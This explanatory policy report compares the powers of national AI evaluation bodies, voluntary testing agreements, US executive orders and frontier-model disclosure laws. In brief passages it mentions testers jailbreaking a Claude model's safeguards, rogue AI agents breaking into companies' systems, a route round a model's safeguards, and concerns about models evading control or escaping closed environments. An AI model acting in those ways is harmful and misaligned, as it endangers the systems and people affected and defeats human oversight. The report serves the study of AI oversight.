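# Powers and duties of national bodies that evaluate and certify AI systems

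## What a national AI evaluation body is, and which ones exist

A national AI evaluation body is a public organisation that tests AI models, or checks their developers (the companies that train the models and put them into use), on behalf of a government. Britain and the United States announced the first two in November 2023. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) counts ten other countries, including France and Japan, that have since set up something similar. Most of these bodies cannot compel a developer to do anything, so they test what developers agree to show them. A few regulators do hold legal powers, notably the European Union's AI Office, which is part of the European Commission. Although the Office serves 27 countries, it belongs in the same comparison because its powers over developers are like those of a national regulator.

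### Frontier models, weights and training compute

An AI model consists mostly of numbers, called weights. The developer starts with billions of random weights and adjusts them, first using trillions of words of text and then many rounds of practice tasks, until the model behaves as the developer wants. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computers can run the model, and can train away its safeguards, without the developer knowing. Many developers therefore keep the weights secret and let outsiders use the model only by sending it queries.

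Other developers publish their models' weights, so an evaluation body can test these open-weight models without anyone's permission. The US body, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), evaluated the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and later assessed GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai. Withdrawing an open-weight model is difficult because copies of it are already on other people's machines.

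Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that go into producing the weights. A common estimate for language models is

training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of weights and D the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training data. The 6 stands for the roughly six operations that training performs on each weight for each token. A model with 400 billion weights and 15 trillion tokens of training text comes to 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13), or 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. Under EU law a general-purpose model above 10^25 FLOP presumptively counts as a "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk", the legal category for the most capable models.

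A frontier model is one at or near the limit of what any model can do at the time. Capability is hard to define in a statute, so lawmakers usually use training compute instead, which a developer can estimate before training starts, when there is no model to test. Compute is a crude substitute because better training methods can let a new model match an older one with a fraction of the compute, and a fixed threshold does not account for this.

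An AI system is the product built around a model, such as a chat assistant or a program that sorts job applications. EU law has separate rules for models and systems.

### Evaluation, audit, inspection, certification and licensing

Suppose the developer of the model with 400 billion weights plans to release it in three months and has noticed that it is good at finding security flaws in software.

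An evaluation measures what a model can do. Evaluators might give it a hundred programs with known flaws and count how many it breaks into, repeat the test with the safeguards off, and then try to prompt the normal version into bypassing its safeguards. Whether the results are acceptable is a separate question. The US institute did this kind of testing on Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November 2024, according to Brookings's *A technical AI government agency plays a vital role* (2025). It compared the model with an earlier Sonnet and two OpenAI models, found improved capabilities, and got past the built-in safeguards with publicly available jailbreak methods. The findings had no legal effect, and the institute had no power to give them any.

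An audit compares the developer's conduct with a standard. The auditor of the example model would read the developer's written safety policy, see that it commits the developer to testing hacking ability before release, and look for the test records and the name of whoever approved the result. The auditor can do all this without querying the model. If the standard is weak, a company can pass an audit with a dangerous model.

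In an inspection, officials visit the developer's premises, read the logs on the company's machines, talk to the engineers and find out who can copy the weights. Inspectors depend much less on the company's choice of documents than auditors who work from documents the company sends them.

Certification is a formal finding, by a body with the authority to make it, that a system or developer meets stated requirements. If no one has set a limit on hacking ability, evaluators can measure the example model's ability precisely but have nothing to certify it against. Britain has not set such limits. In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee identified ten gaps in the country's arrangements for AI safety, and listed missing definitions of acceptable harms and risk thresholds first.

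A licence is permission from a public authority, without which the activity is unlawful. A law may make a certificate one of the conditions for getting it. A developer that needs a licence cannot lawfully release its model until officials agree, whereas if the authority only has a power to stop a release, the example model goes out in three months unless officials act in time. None of the bodies in the table below licenses frontier models.

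### Five steps of oversight

Overseeing a developer involves five steps, and a government can grant or withhold powers at each of them.

1. Learning who is developing. The authority has to know that the example model exists, preferably while it is still in training. It learns this from a declaration: information that the developer must give routinely, without an incident or a request. In the EU, according to the European Commission, a developer has to tell the Commission once it knows that a model it is working on will rank among the most advanced.
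2. Receiving reports. If the example model breaks into a computer outside its test environment, the developer has to send an incident report within a fixed time.
3. Testing. Evaluators need model access, which can mean anything from queries alone up to the weights, source code and internal records.
4. Inspecting. Officials check on the spot whether the declarations and reports match what the developer is doing.
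5. Ordering changes. The authority tells the developer to add safeguards, limit who may use the model or take it off the market, and can impose a penalty for refusal.

A gap at one step weakens the others. An authority cannot ask to test a model it does not know exists. Its test results are only advice unless it can give orders, and it has to rely on the developer's own evidence if it gives orders without testing. Voluntary cooperation can fill some of these gaps for a while, but the Commons committee objects that a developer can still keep officials away from a model until it is on sale, stay silent about an incident, or do nothing when officials disagree with it about whether a model is safe.

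### Technical institutes, regulators and private certifiers

Technical institutes test models and have no powers over developers. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes itself as a research organisation within a government department, with more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year. It was called the AI Safety Institute until early 2025. It has access to unreleased models only by agreement. In autumn 2026, the White House asked US developers to hold new models back from it, and 17 days passed before access resumed.

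The American counterpart has had three names. The Commerce Department announced it in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 it became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which NIST (2025) said would be industry's main government contact for testing. By November 2026 it was the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), because the federal government had adopted "super intelligence" as its term for artificial intelligence (Terrill, 2026, *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon*). The center receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

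NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page lists the center's tasks, which include making voluntary agreements with developers, evaluating AI systems with a focus on risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, assessing foreign systems, and guarding American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by other governments. None of these tasks gives the center power over developers, and that was deliberate. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told an audience in May 2025 that "we're not going to regulate it", according to ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. The center also had no statute of its own in June 2026, when a House committee voted unanimously for a bill to give it one, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

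Japan, Singapore and Canada set up their institutes in 2024. Japan's is in an agency that promotes information technology and Singapore's is in a university research centre, neither of which is an obvious place for a regulator. Australia also has an institute, and AISI agreed in May 2026 to share research findings with it. An international network has linked such bodies since November 2024. The EU is also a member, and its AI Office can compel cooperation that the other bodies can only request.

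There is a case for not giving regulatory powers to the bodies that test AI systems. Brookings wanted a centre of expertise that companies would use voluntarily, and pointed to NIST's work on facial recognition. Since 2017 NIST has tested algorithms that developers chose to submit, and has ranked them by accuracy across sex, age and racial background. Buyers use the rankings, which gives sellers a reason to take part. Developers of frontier models have less reason to volunteer, because a bad result may delay a valuable release and a good one adds little to sales. Even so, Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities through voluntary evaluations before release. They also warn that AISI can no longer take its access for granted.

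British critics mostly object to the lack of enforcement after a test. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a research group, argued in July 2026 that AISI had built world-class technical capacity but remained disconnected from regulatory action, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026). The institute wanted a dedicated regulator that could compel access to models and set conditions for their release. In *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a new AI law, and its chair called for a single regulator "with the teeth to ensure enforcement".

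Regulators, such as the EU's AI Office, have statutory powers. Since 2 August 2026 the Office has been able to demand information and model access, require safeguards, impose fines and have a model withdrawn. In *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, Christoph (2026) placed these among the most far-reaching powers any government has claimed over frontier AI. The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

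The EU's powers also reach developers abroad. The Commons committee noted that companies in the United States and China, outside Britain's jurisdiction, develop most of the leading models. The EU faces much the same problem, but its AI Act covers anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based (consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). Britain could legislate in the same way. Such a law gives regulators less power over a model that a foreign developer keeps for its own use.

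South Korea has separate public bodies for testing and enforcement. Its AI safety institute, founded in November 2024, does research and testing, while the Ministry of Science and ICT enforces the AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026. The ministry can demand materials, investigate suspected breaches and order a company to stop or correct them. In the United States, the states hold the legal powers. Under California's law on frontier models, SB 53, developers send incident reports to the Office of Emergency Services, and the state's attorney general can sue for penalties. A New York law that takes effect in January 2027 places a similar office within the state's financial regulator.

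Private certifiers work under public authority. EU member states authorise companies known as notified bodies to check certain high-risk AI systems, but not frontier models as such. The EU has moved the deadlines for high-risk systems to 2027 and 2028, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). In the United States, the government would license private auditors, called independent verification organisations, under the proposed FRONTIER Act. Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest a more modest arrangement for Britain, in which the national accreditation service would certify the firms that test AI systems.

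The table shows what the main public bodies could compel in December 2026.

| Body | Founded | Legal basis | Compel information | Compel testing | Enter premises | Stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | November 2023 | No statute; part of a government department | No | No | No | No |
| US CAISSI (formerly CAISI) | November 2023 | Part of NIST; no statute of its own as of June 2026 | No | No | No | No |
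| Institutes of Japan, Singapore and Canada | 2024 | Government decisions | No | No | No | No |
| EU AI Office | 2024 | AI Act; powers over models since August 2026 | Yes | Yes | For some AI systems; not a listed power over models | Can restrict, withdraw or recall a model; no approval before release |
| South Korea's Ministry of Science and ICT | Role under the act since January 2026 | AI Basic Act | Yes | No express power | Yes, on a suspected breach | Can order a company to stop a breach |
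| California Office of Emergency Services | Role under the law since January 2026 | SB 53 | Receives mandatory reports | No | No | No |

The AI Office's entry under "premises" is the least settled. The Commission's own summary of its powers over models does not mention on-site inspection. The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 to give the Office the power to inspect on site, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*, which describes this power alongside the Office's exclusive competence over certain AI systems. Those systems include, with exceptions, products that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* by the Slovenian regulator AKOS. A chat assistant from a frontier developer would normally qualify. Inspectors might therefore have a clear right to examine the assistant on site, but a much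 less clear right to examine how the company trained the underlying model.

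## Testing by agreement in the United States and Britain

Britain's AISI and its American counterpart test models under agreements they negotiate with developers, because neither can require a developer to provide access. Each agreement sets which models the developer will provide and in what form, how long the testers get, and who sees the results. Both institutes have tested many models this way. In 2026 the White House became much more involved in these arrangements, first with a secret framework and then by asking American companies to withhold new models from the British.

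### What the agreements provide

On 5 May 2026 the American center, then called CAISI, announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Its 2024 partnerships with Anthropic and OpenAI continued under updated memoranda, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). The center had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, including some of advanced models unavailable to the public, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. That is a respectable number for a small office, but the count doesn't show how long the testers spent on each model or whether any developer changed its plans afterwards.

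Developers frequently give CAISI versions of their models that customers don't get, with safeguards reduced or removed. Testers who have only the normal version will mostly record refusals and learn little about what someone who stole the weights could do with them.

The agreements also allow testing in classified settings. Evaluators from other agencies can take part and give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of government experts that CAISI convenes. A developer cannot easily run such tests itself, because most of its staff lack access to what the government knows about weapons or foreign hackers.

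Microsoft said it would work with government scientists to build shared datasets and workflows for testing its models and to "probe unexpected behaviors", according to Insurance Journal's *Microsoft, Google and xAI to Give Government Early Access to AI Models* (2026). Microsoft signed a similar agreement with AISI.

NIST did not announce a minimum testing period in May. A developer that plans to release a model in three months could offer the testers three weeks or three days.

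The findings go to the developer and to other parts of the government, and the public sees only some of them. NIST hopes the result will be "voluntary product improvements", so the developer decides whether to fix a problem, delay the release or carry on. This arrangement works best when the testers find a flaw that the company can repair cheaply and would not want criminals to find later. Most of the dozens of vulnerabilities that Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit AISI with finding are probably of this kind. An agreement is much weaker when the testers find a dangerous ability that no one knows how to remove, because the only remedy may be to hold the model back, and the company bears the whole cost.

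### The June order

The May agreements fulfilled a pledge from July 2025, but by the time CAISI signed them the White House was considering stronger measures. In April Anthropic had announced Mythos, a model adept at finding weak points in cyber defences. The White House opposed Anthropic's plan to widen access to it, according to Claims Journal's *Google, Microsoft to Give US Agency Early Access to AI Models* (2026). The day before CAISI announced the agreements, news outlets reported that the administration might require clearance for new models.

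President Trump signed a milder order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June. It sets up a classified benchmark, or standard set of tests, for the cyber abilities of AI models. A model that crosses a threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers foreign intelligence and protects sensitive government systems, decides which models qualify after consulting other security and science officials. The order does not mention CAISI and gives its parent, NIST, only a consulting role in designing the process. The benchmark does not cover biological or chemical weapons, which are part of CAISI's work.

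A developer can take three optional steps under the order. It can ask the government whether a model in development is covered. It can give the government access for up to 30 days before it releases the model to "other trusted partners". It can also work with officials to choose those partners, who get the model early so they can strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

The 30 days are counted back from the release to trusted partners, which normally comes before the public release. If a developer plans to give a model to selected hospitals and banks on 1 September and to everyone on 1 October, the government's period begins on 2 August at the earliest. Thirty days is the maximum, so a developer that offers five days complies with the order.

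Section 3(c) bars officials from reading these provisions as authority for mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits. Congress could still pass a licensing law, and a president could sign another order under some other legal authority. The order also creates no rights enforceable in court against the government, so a company that thinks the NSA has misjudged its model cannot sue under the order.

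### The unpublished framework

The order gave officials 60 days to design the voluntary framework. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that they finished it at the start of August, weeks after rogue AI agents had broken into companies' systems. According to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026), the companies that attended the White House meeting agreed to the framework, but the administration did not plan to publish it.

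What outsiders know comes mainly from people who attended briefings. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reported the following terms:

- A covered model is closed, meaning that its developer keeps the weights, and has state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. The framework clearly defines neither "state-of-the-art" nor "national security risk".
- During the review the model stays in a high-security environment, with limits on employees' access and detailed logs of who uses it.
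- Officials from several parts of the administration take part, and no single office runs the review.
- Officials encouraged companies to submit models as close as possible to public release.

The security rules make sense, since a developer will be reluctant to lend its most valuable product to an office that might leak it. The preference for nearly finished models is harder to judge, because testing them gives results that apply to what the public will use but leaves the developer little time to change anything.

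The framework's oddest choice is to leave out open-weight models. It expressly excludes them once they are published, and recalling them at that point would be hard anyway. That is a reason to test them before publication, when they are as easy to test as closed models.

The framework was still secret in September, CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the records and sued for them. The government handed over 132 pages, which revealed very little, according to *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026). A coalition of groups from the left and right also wanted the text published. Stan (2026) pointed out in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the companies that had read the rules were big ones, and that officials had largely left open-source developers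 out of the preview.

Keeping the benchmark itself secret makes sense because developers could train their models on published test questions, and adversaries might learn from the questions which attacks worry the government most. These risks do not explain why a small company cannot find out how long a review lasts or who counts as a trusted partner.

Some observers doubt that the system is voluntary. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, called it a "de facto" licensing system. The Royal United Services Institute, a British defence research group, put "voluntary" in quotation marks in *Gatekeeping the Frontier* and noted that the government issued a directive three days after Anthropic launched its Fable 5 model, amid concern over technologies essential to national security and a disagreement about a possible way round the model's safeguards. The order had been out for only ten days.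 A developer that has seen the White House oppose one release and act within days of another has reason to accept a request for early access, whatever section 3(c) provides.

At the end of September Trump added a "morally binding" agreement, the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, signed by leading AI executives. Companies promise to have internal controls and bring in external auditors to check them. According to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers*, they can apparently choose their own auditors and keep the findings private, and the text mentions no consequences for a breach. *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026) reports that in October the president's AI task force called incident reports mandatory but announced no penalties.

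Senators Maria Cantwell and Mike Rounds urged the administration in an October letter to go further and mandate safety standards and independent testing, including tests of whether models can escape the closed environments in which developers run them (Johnson, 2026, *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security*). Members of Congress have also proposed bills to make testing compulsory or to let officials block a release.

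### Which government tests first

In late September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to let American agencies review new models before AISI tested them. Stan's *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (2026) gives the stated reason as "because they're American companies". Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) gives a more practical reason, that the administration wanted to secure American systems before companies shared the models with partners.

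If a new model can find flaws in software that American hospitals use, the American government has some practical reason to want to hear first. But Britain is a close ally, and its hospitals use much of the same software. Two governments testing at once would also find more flaws than either alone.

A rule that American agencies test first can shorten or delay British testing without forbidding it. If a developer allows six weeks for outside testing and American agencies use their full 30 days, AISI has 12 days left. If the developer allows only a month, AISI starts after the release.

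The request immediately led Anthropic to decline to submit a model to AISI, for the second time in a month (Kelly, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, 2026). On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had changed its mind and that companies could again give AISI early access (The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models*, 2026). AISI had no legal means of shortening the 17-day pause. Two days after the Telegraph's report, Conner still listed as an open question whether the secret framework prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

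The White House was also becoming more involved with the American testing center. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited two White House officials to help manage the center in about April, and the administration planned to move three of the center's senior staff to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). By November, White House officials had asked staff to report to them informally, according to PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026). Closer ties may help the center get answers from other agencies, but they also make it harder for a foreign partner to treat a technical arrangement with the center as separate from American politics.

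### The British debate

The Ada Lovelace Institute and others had criticised Britain's arrangements before the September request. A parliamentary committee also called for a dedicated AI bill that month. The pause in testing was a concrete example of what both the critics and the committee were worried about.

Prime Minister Andy Burnham has instead indicated that international principles should come before a British bill, as Business Quarter reported in *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). On 30 November he proposed a "Manchester Compact", which Britain would pursue through its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies. The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use, according to the Prime Minister's Office in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026).

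The case for this order is that the leading developers are mostly foreign. If Britain acts alone, a company might release its models there late or not at all, and a demand that several large economies make together is harder to refuse. But the G20 includes the United States, and Trump has repeatedly dismissed binding safety requirements for developers, so a compact that every member can accept may be vague.

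Even a strong compact would not give AISI access to anything, because governments would only be making promises to each other. Britain would still need its own law to bind a company. Ministers could draft that law while the talks continue. Waiting makes sense mainly if they expect the talks to change what the law should contain, or fear that a British bill would offend the US government.

### Should testing be compulsory?

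Supporters of compulsory testing argue that a government needs to know what a frontier model can do before the public gets it. Under an agreement, the developer can refuse to hand the model over, hand it over late, choose the terms, or obey another government that tells it to hold back. A government that relies on agreements therefore cannot count on learning what the model can do before its release. Defenders of agreements have a reply to each step of this argument, some better than others.

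Outright refusals seem to have been rare. CAISI's 40 evaluations show that developers will take part when they get free expert testing and some protection from blame if things go wrong later. Anthropic's second refusal followed the White House request, so it is poor evidence of the company's own wishes. But this record comes from companies that chose to sign. A developer is most likely to refuse when it expects a bad result or is racing a competitor to release, which is also when a government most needs to see the model. Unrelated disputes can also make a developer less willing to cooperate. In May, Anthropic was in two lawsuits with the Defense Department over whether the department could declare it a supply-chain risk, and Claims Journal noted that the dispute might complicate a testing agreement.

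Agreements are much quicker to set up than laws. The American institute was testing models about a year after the government announced it, while the EU's AI Office waited about two years for its powers over models. Officials can also renegotiate an agreement when the technology changes, as CAISI did with its partnerships from 2024. This is a strong argument for using agreements while a legislature decides whether to pass a law, but a weaker one against ever passing it. A statute could guarantee testers a minimum period before each release, whereas the June order sets only a maximum.

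The best argument for agreements is that companies cooperate better under them than under legal orders. Testing a frontier model well takes help from the engineers who built it, who know which settings and tools bring out its full ability. A careless test can make a dangerous model look harmless. A company that receives a formal demand may send it to its lawyers and supply the minimum, and it is hard to imagine a legal order producing Microsoft's joint work on datasets.

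However, the company helps decide what the testers see. The large developers agreed to the August framework in private, and the public cannot check what they got in return. A law could compel basic access and let companies offer more, though it is uncertain whether they still would. The EU's AI Office has not held its powers long enough for anyone to know whether those powers make engineers less forthcoming.

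The September request shows that another state's instructions can interfere with testing by agreement. Trust between the governments may have helped to end it, and defenders of agreements can fairly point out that 17 days is less time than a court case would have taken. A British law would still protect well against informal pressure of this kind, because a company with a legal duty in Britain could have told the White House that it had no choice. The law would protect Britain poorly against a determined American government. If Washington issued a binding order, the company would have to break one country's law or keep the model out of Britain, which is a smaller market than the United States.

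Defenders of agreements also worry that officials who can insist on testing a model may take their time, and that a duty to submit a model could turn into a need for permission to release it. Section 3(c) reflects this fear. A legislature can require submission without requiring permission by giving testers a fixed period, after which the developer may release the model even if testing is unfinished. The developer would lose some secrecy and staff time but keep its release date.

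The American experience also makes it doubtful that agreements keep governments out of release decisions. The White House opposed wider access to Mythos even though there was no licensing law. Companies outside the August meetings do not know what standard the government will apply to them, whereas a company under a published statute would at least know the deadline, the test for coverage and where to appeal.

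## Who must declare what to the authority

Under a testing agreement, officials see the models that a developer offers them. A declaration law requires developers to report information before any official asks for it. The EU, South Korea, California, New York and Illinois have passed such laws for the largest models. The laws cover different companies and vary widely in how much information they give officials about models that a developer uses only internally.

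### How a law picks out developers

Lawmakers usually start with training compute. The EU's line is 10^25 FLOP, and the line in California and New York is ten times higher. Take a model with 200 billion weights and 15 trillion tokens of training text:

6 × (2 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP

The model's training compute is above the European threshold but less than a fifth of the American one, so the developer must notify the European Commission but has no obligations under the two states' frontier laws. A model of this size would need about 83 trillion tokens to reach the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP. It passes the European threshold after 8.3 trillion tokens, a little over halfway through training. The developer cannot wait until then to notify, because it chose the model's size and the amount of data in advance and so already knows that the model will qualify.

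The formula covers only the main training run, but the EU and the states also count later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good answers as it practises tasks. N includes only the weights the model uses on each token, which in many recent models are a small part of the total. A model with a trillion weights that uses 40 billion of them at a time takes 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP to train on the same 15 trillion tokens. This is below both thresholds, although the model has five times as many weights as the first one.

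The largest models are far above both thresholds. *Over eight months of progress in two*, a forum post, puts Anthropic's Mythos at around 10^27 FLOP, a figure its author calls speculation.

California and New York add a revenue test. A developer is a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Only large developers must publish a safety framework and report on internal use. Smaller frontier developers must publish a short report with each release and must report serious incidents. Few companies may currently meet both tests, according to KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026).

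A developer's revenue indicates whether it can afford the paperwork, but it is a poor measure of how dangerous its models are. A laboratory that has raised $5 billion from investors and trains a model with 10^27 FLOP counts as a smaller developer in both states if it sells nothing.

A third method is to test what the model can do, as with the classified cyber benchmark in the June 2026 presidential order. This comes closest to measuring what governments worry about, but officials cannot use it to learn of a training run that has just begun.

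Under Articles 51 and 52 of the EU's AI Act, the Commission can designate a model as posing systemic risk even if its training compute is below the threshold of 10^25 FLOP. It can do so on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. The criteria include benchmark results, the size of the training data and the number of users. Designation can therefore cover a dangerous small model, but only if someone identifies it. A developer whose model is above the threshold can argue that it exceptionally poses no such risk.

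### What developers have to declare now

**European Union.** Under Article 52, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the compute test or of learning that it will. Officials can therefore hear about a model before training ends, which none of the American state laws guarantees. Article 53 requires the developer to keep up-to-date technical documentation on how it trained and tested the model, and to give this to the AI Office on request. Companies that have signed the EU's voluntary code of practice also promise to send the Office their safety frameworks and a report on each model they release.

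It is unclear whether the act's duties cover models used only inside the company. The duties fall on whoever places a model on the EU market. Recital 97, part of the act's explanatory preamble, excludes models that a developer uses for purely internal processes, if these are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. But under the same recital, models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations. If a developer keeps its best model for its own research, it could cite the recital to argue that the model is exempt, and the AI Office could cite it to argue that the duties apply.

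**California.** According to the text of the law in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), a large developer must publish a framework that describes how it assesses catastrophic risks, decides whether to release a model and protects the weights. It must follow the framework, review it every year, and publish and justify any material change within 30 days. By the time it releases each new frontier model, it must also publish a report that summarises its risk assessments and any involvement of outside evaluators.

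The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping with weapons of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

California expressly requires large developers to report on internal use. Every three months, a large developer must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from its internal use of its models. It may choose another reasonable schedule if it informs the office in writing. A developer that makes no assessment has nothing to summarise, but it would probably be breaching its own framework, which must cover internal use.

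**New York.** Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Much of the text (New York State Senate, 2026) matches California's almost word for word, but New York is somewhat stricter in places. The framework must describe "in detail" how the developer handles each risk, and the state office must agree to any departure from the three-month schedule. The office can also add reporting requirements by regulation.

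New York's main addition is a register. From 1 January 2027, the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. The duty covers developing and operating a model, so it applies even to a company that has released nothing. The statement lists the company's names, addresses, main owners and three contacts. The developer renews it every two years, or sooner if the details change materially or a model changes owner, and pays a share of the office's costs. The office can impose a penalty of $1,000 for each day without a filing, or $365,000 a year, which is less than 0.1 per cent of the revenue of the smallest company on the register.

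Registration is already open, and New York's attorney general announced an AI enforcement unit on 17 November, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). The statute's list of what developers must declare includes no facts about their models. The office will know who owns 5 per cent of a private developer, but it will not know whether that developer has just started its largest training run unless it uses its power to ask for more.

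**Illinois.** KPMG describes the state's new law as an adaptation of California's and New York's, with outside audits added.

Article 32 of South Korea's AI Basic Act requires developers of systems above a compute threshold to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, and to submit the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. An enforcement decree sets the threshold at 10^26 FLOP and adds conditions about how advanced the system is and how seriously it could affect people. The act gives no date for submission and leaves the details to the minister. Large foreign companies without a Korean office must appoint a local representative, who can submit the results for them. The act defines a developer as someone who develops and provides AI, so it probably doesn't cover a model that a company keeps to itself.

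| Law | Main test | What the authority receives | When | Models used only inside the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP, or designation | Notification; technical documentation on request | Within two weeks of meeting the test or knowing that the model will | Unclear |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 FLOP and $500 million in revenue | Summaries of risk from internal use | Every three months, or on the developer's own reasonable schedule | Yes |
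| New York's RAISE Act | Same as California | Registration; summaries of risk from internal use | Registration by 1 January 2027, then every two years; summaries every three months or as agreed | Yes |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | 10^26 FLOP and further conditions | Results of risk management | No date in the act | Probably not |

China's filing system is closer to approval before release than to a declaration.

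### The federal rule that lapsed

The United States briefly had a national reporting duty under President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed on 30 October 2023. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives presidents powers over industry for national defence. Developers had to tell the Commerce Department about any model they were training, or planned to train, with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Their reports had to cover the training, the ownership and protection of the weights, and the results of safety tests. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report each cluster's location and computing power.

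The administration began to implement the rule in January 2024. Boak (2024) reported in *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act* that companies had by then committed to certain categories of safety test but did not yet have to meet a common standard. Officials could therefore receive results for two models and be unable to tell which was safer. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed making the reports quarterly, but it had not finished that regulation when the administration changed.

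President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term. The reporting duty rested on a presidential order, so he could end it without Congress. On 23 January he signed another order, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, which treated his predecessor's AI policies as obstacles to innovation.

No routine federal reporting duty replaced the revoked one. Federal officials now rely on testing agreements and on the June 2026 order, under which a developer may ask whether its model is covered. California adopted the same 10^26 threshold eight months after the revocation, but its Office of Emergency Services receives less information than the Commerce Department was supposed to. It is not notified of training runs or given a list of computing clusters.

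### The registry in the FRONTIER Act

The proposed FRONTIER Act would bring back a federal duty, this time by statute. The text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) keeps the line at 10^26 operations and divides the developers above it into tiers, which it measures over the previous 36 months:

- A frontier developer has trained, or started to train, a model above the line.
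- A large frontier developer has also had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development.
- A very large one has had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion.

Counting spending improves on the states' revenue test, since a company can spend heavily on training long before it has many customers. But a developer has to meet both conditions, so the laboratory with $5 billion from investors and no sales would still fall outside the large tier.

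Large developers would register with a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The duty would begin a year after the law passed, or 90 days after a company first qualified if that came later. A developer could not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model without a current statement, which it would renew every year. The statement would list names, addresses, owners and contacts, closely following New York's requirements. The government would publish the list of registered companies. The penalty would be $10,000 a day, ten times New York's.

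Large developers would also send the Under Secretary a summary of the risks from internal use every three months, or on another schedule that the Under Secretary accepts. A frontier developer that blacked out part of a document it had to publish would give the government the full version. California and New York only require the developer to keep the full text for five years.

The bill would prevent states from imposing new obligations for catastrophic-risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting, and is aimed at the laws of California, New York and Illinois, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office. If officials neglected the federal registry, the states could do little to make up for it.

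### Efficient and distilled models

If the compute needed to reach a given level of ability halves each year, a model that needs 10^26 FLOP now will need 2.5 × 10^25 in two years, and its developer will not have to declare anything to California or New York.

The Carnegie Endowment (2025) observed in October 2025 that the 10^26 threshold did not cover DeepSeek's latest models, even though the US testing center had found them far easier to hijack and jailbreak than similar models from OpenAI and Anthropic. This example is less decisive than it looks, because weak safeguards make a model dangerous only if it is capable of causing harm, which jailbreak tests do not measure. A July analysis by the Carnegie Endowment (2025) raised the more serious concern that smaller models could reach worrying capabilities through more efficient training.

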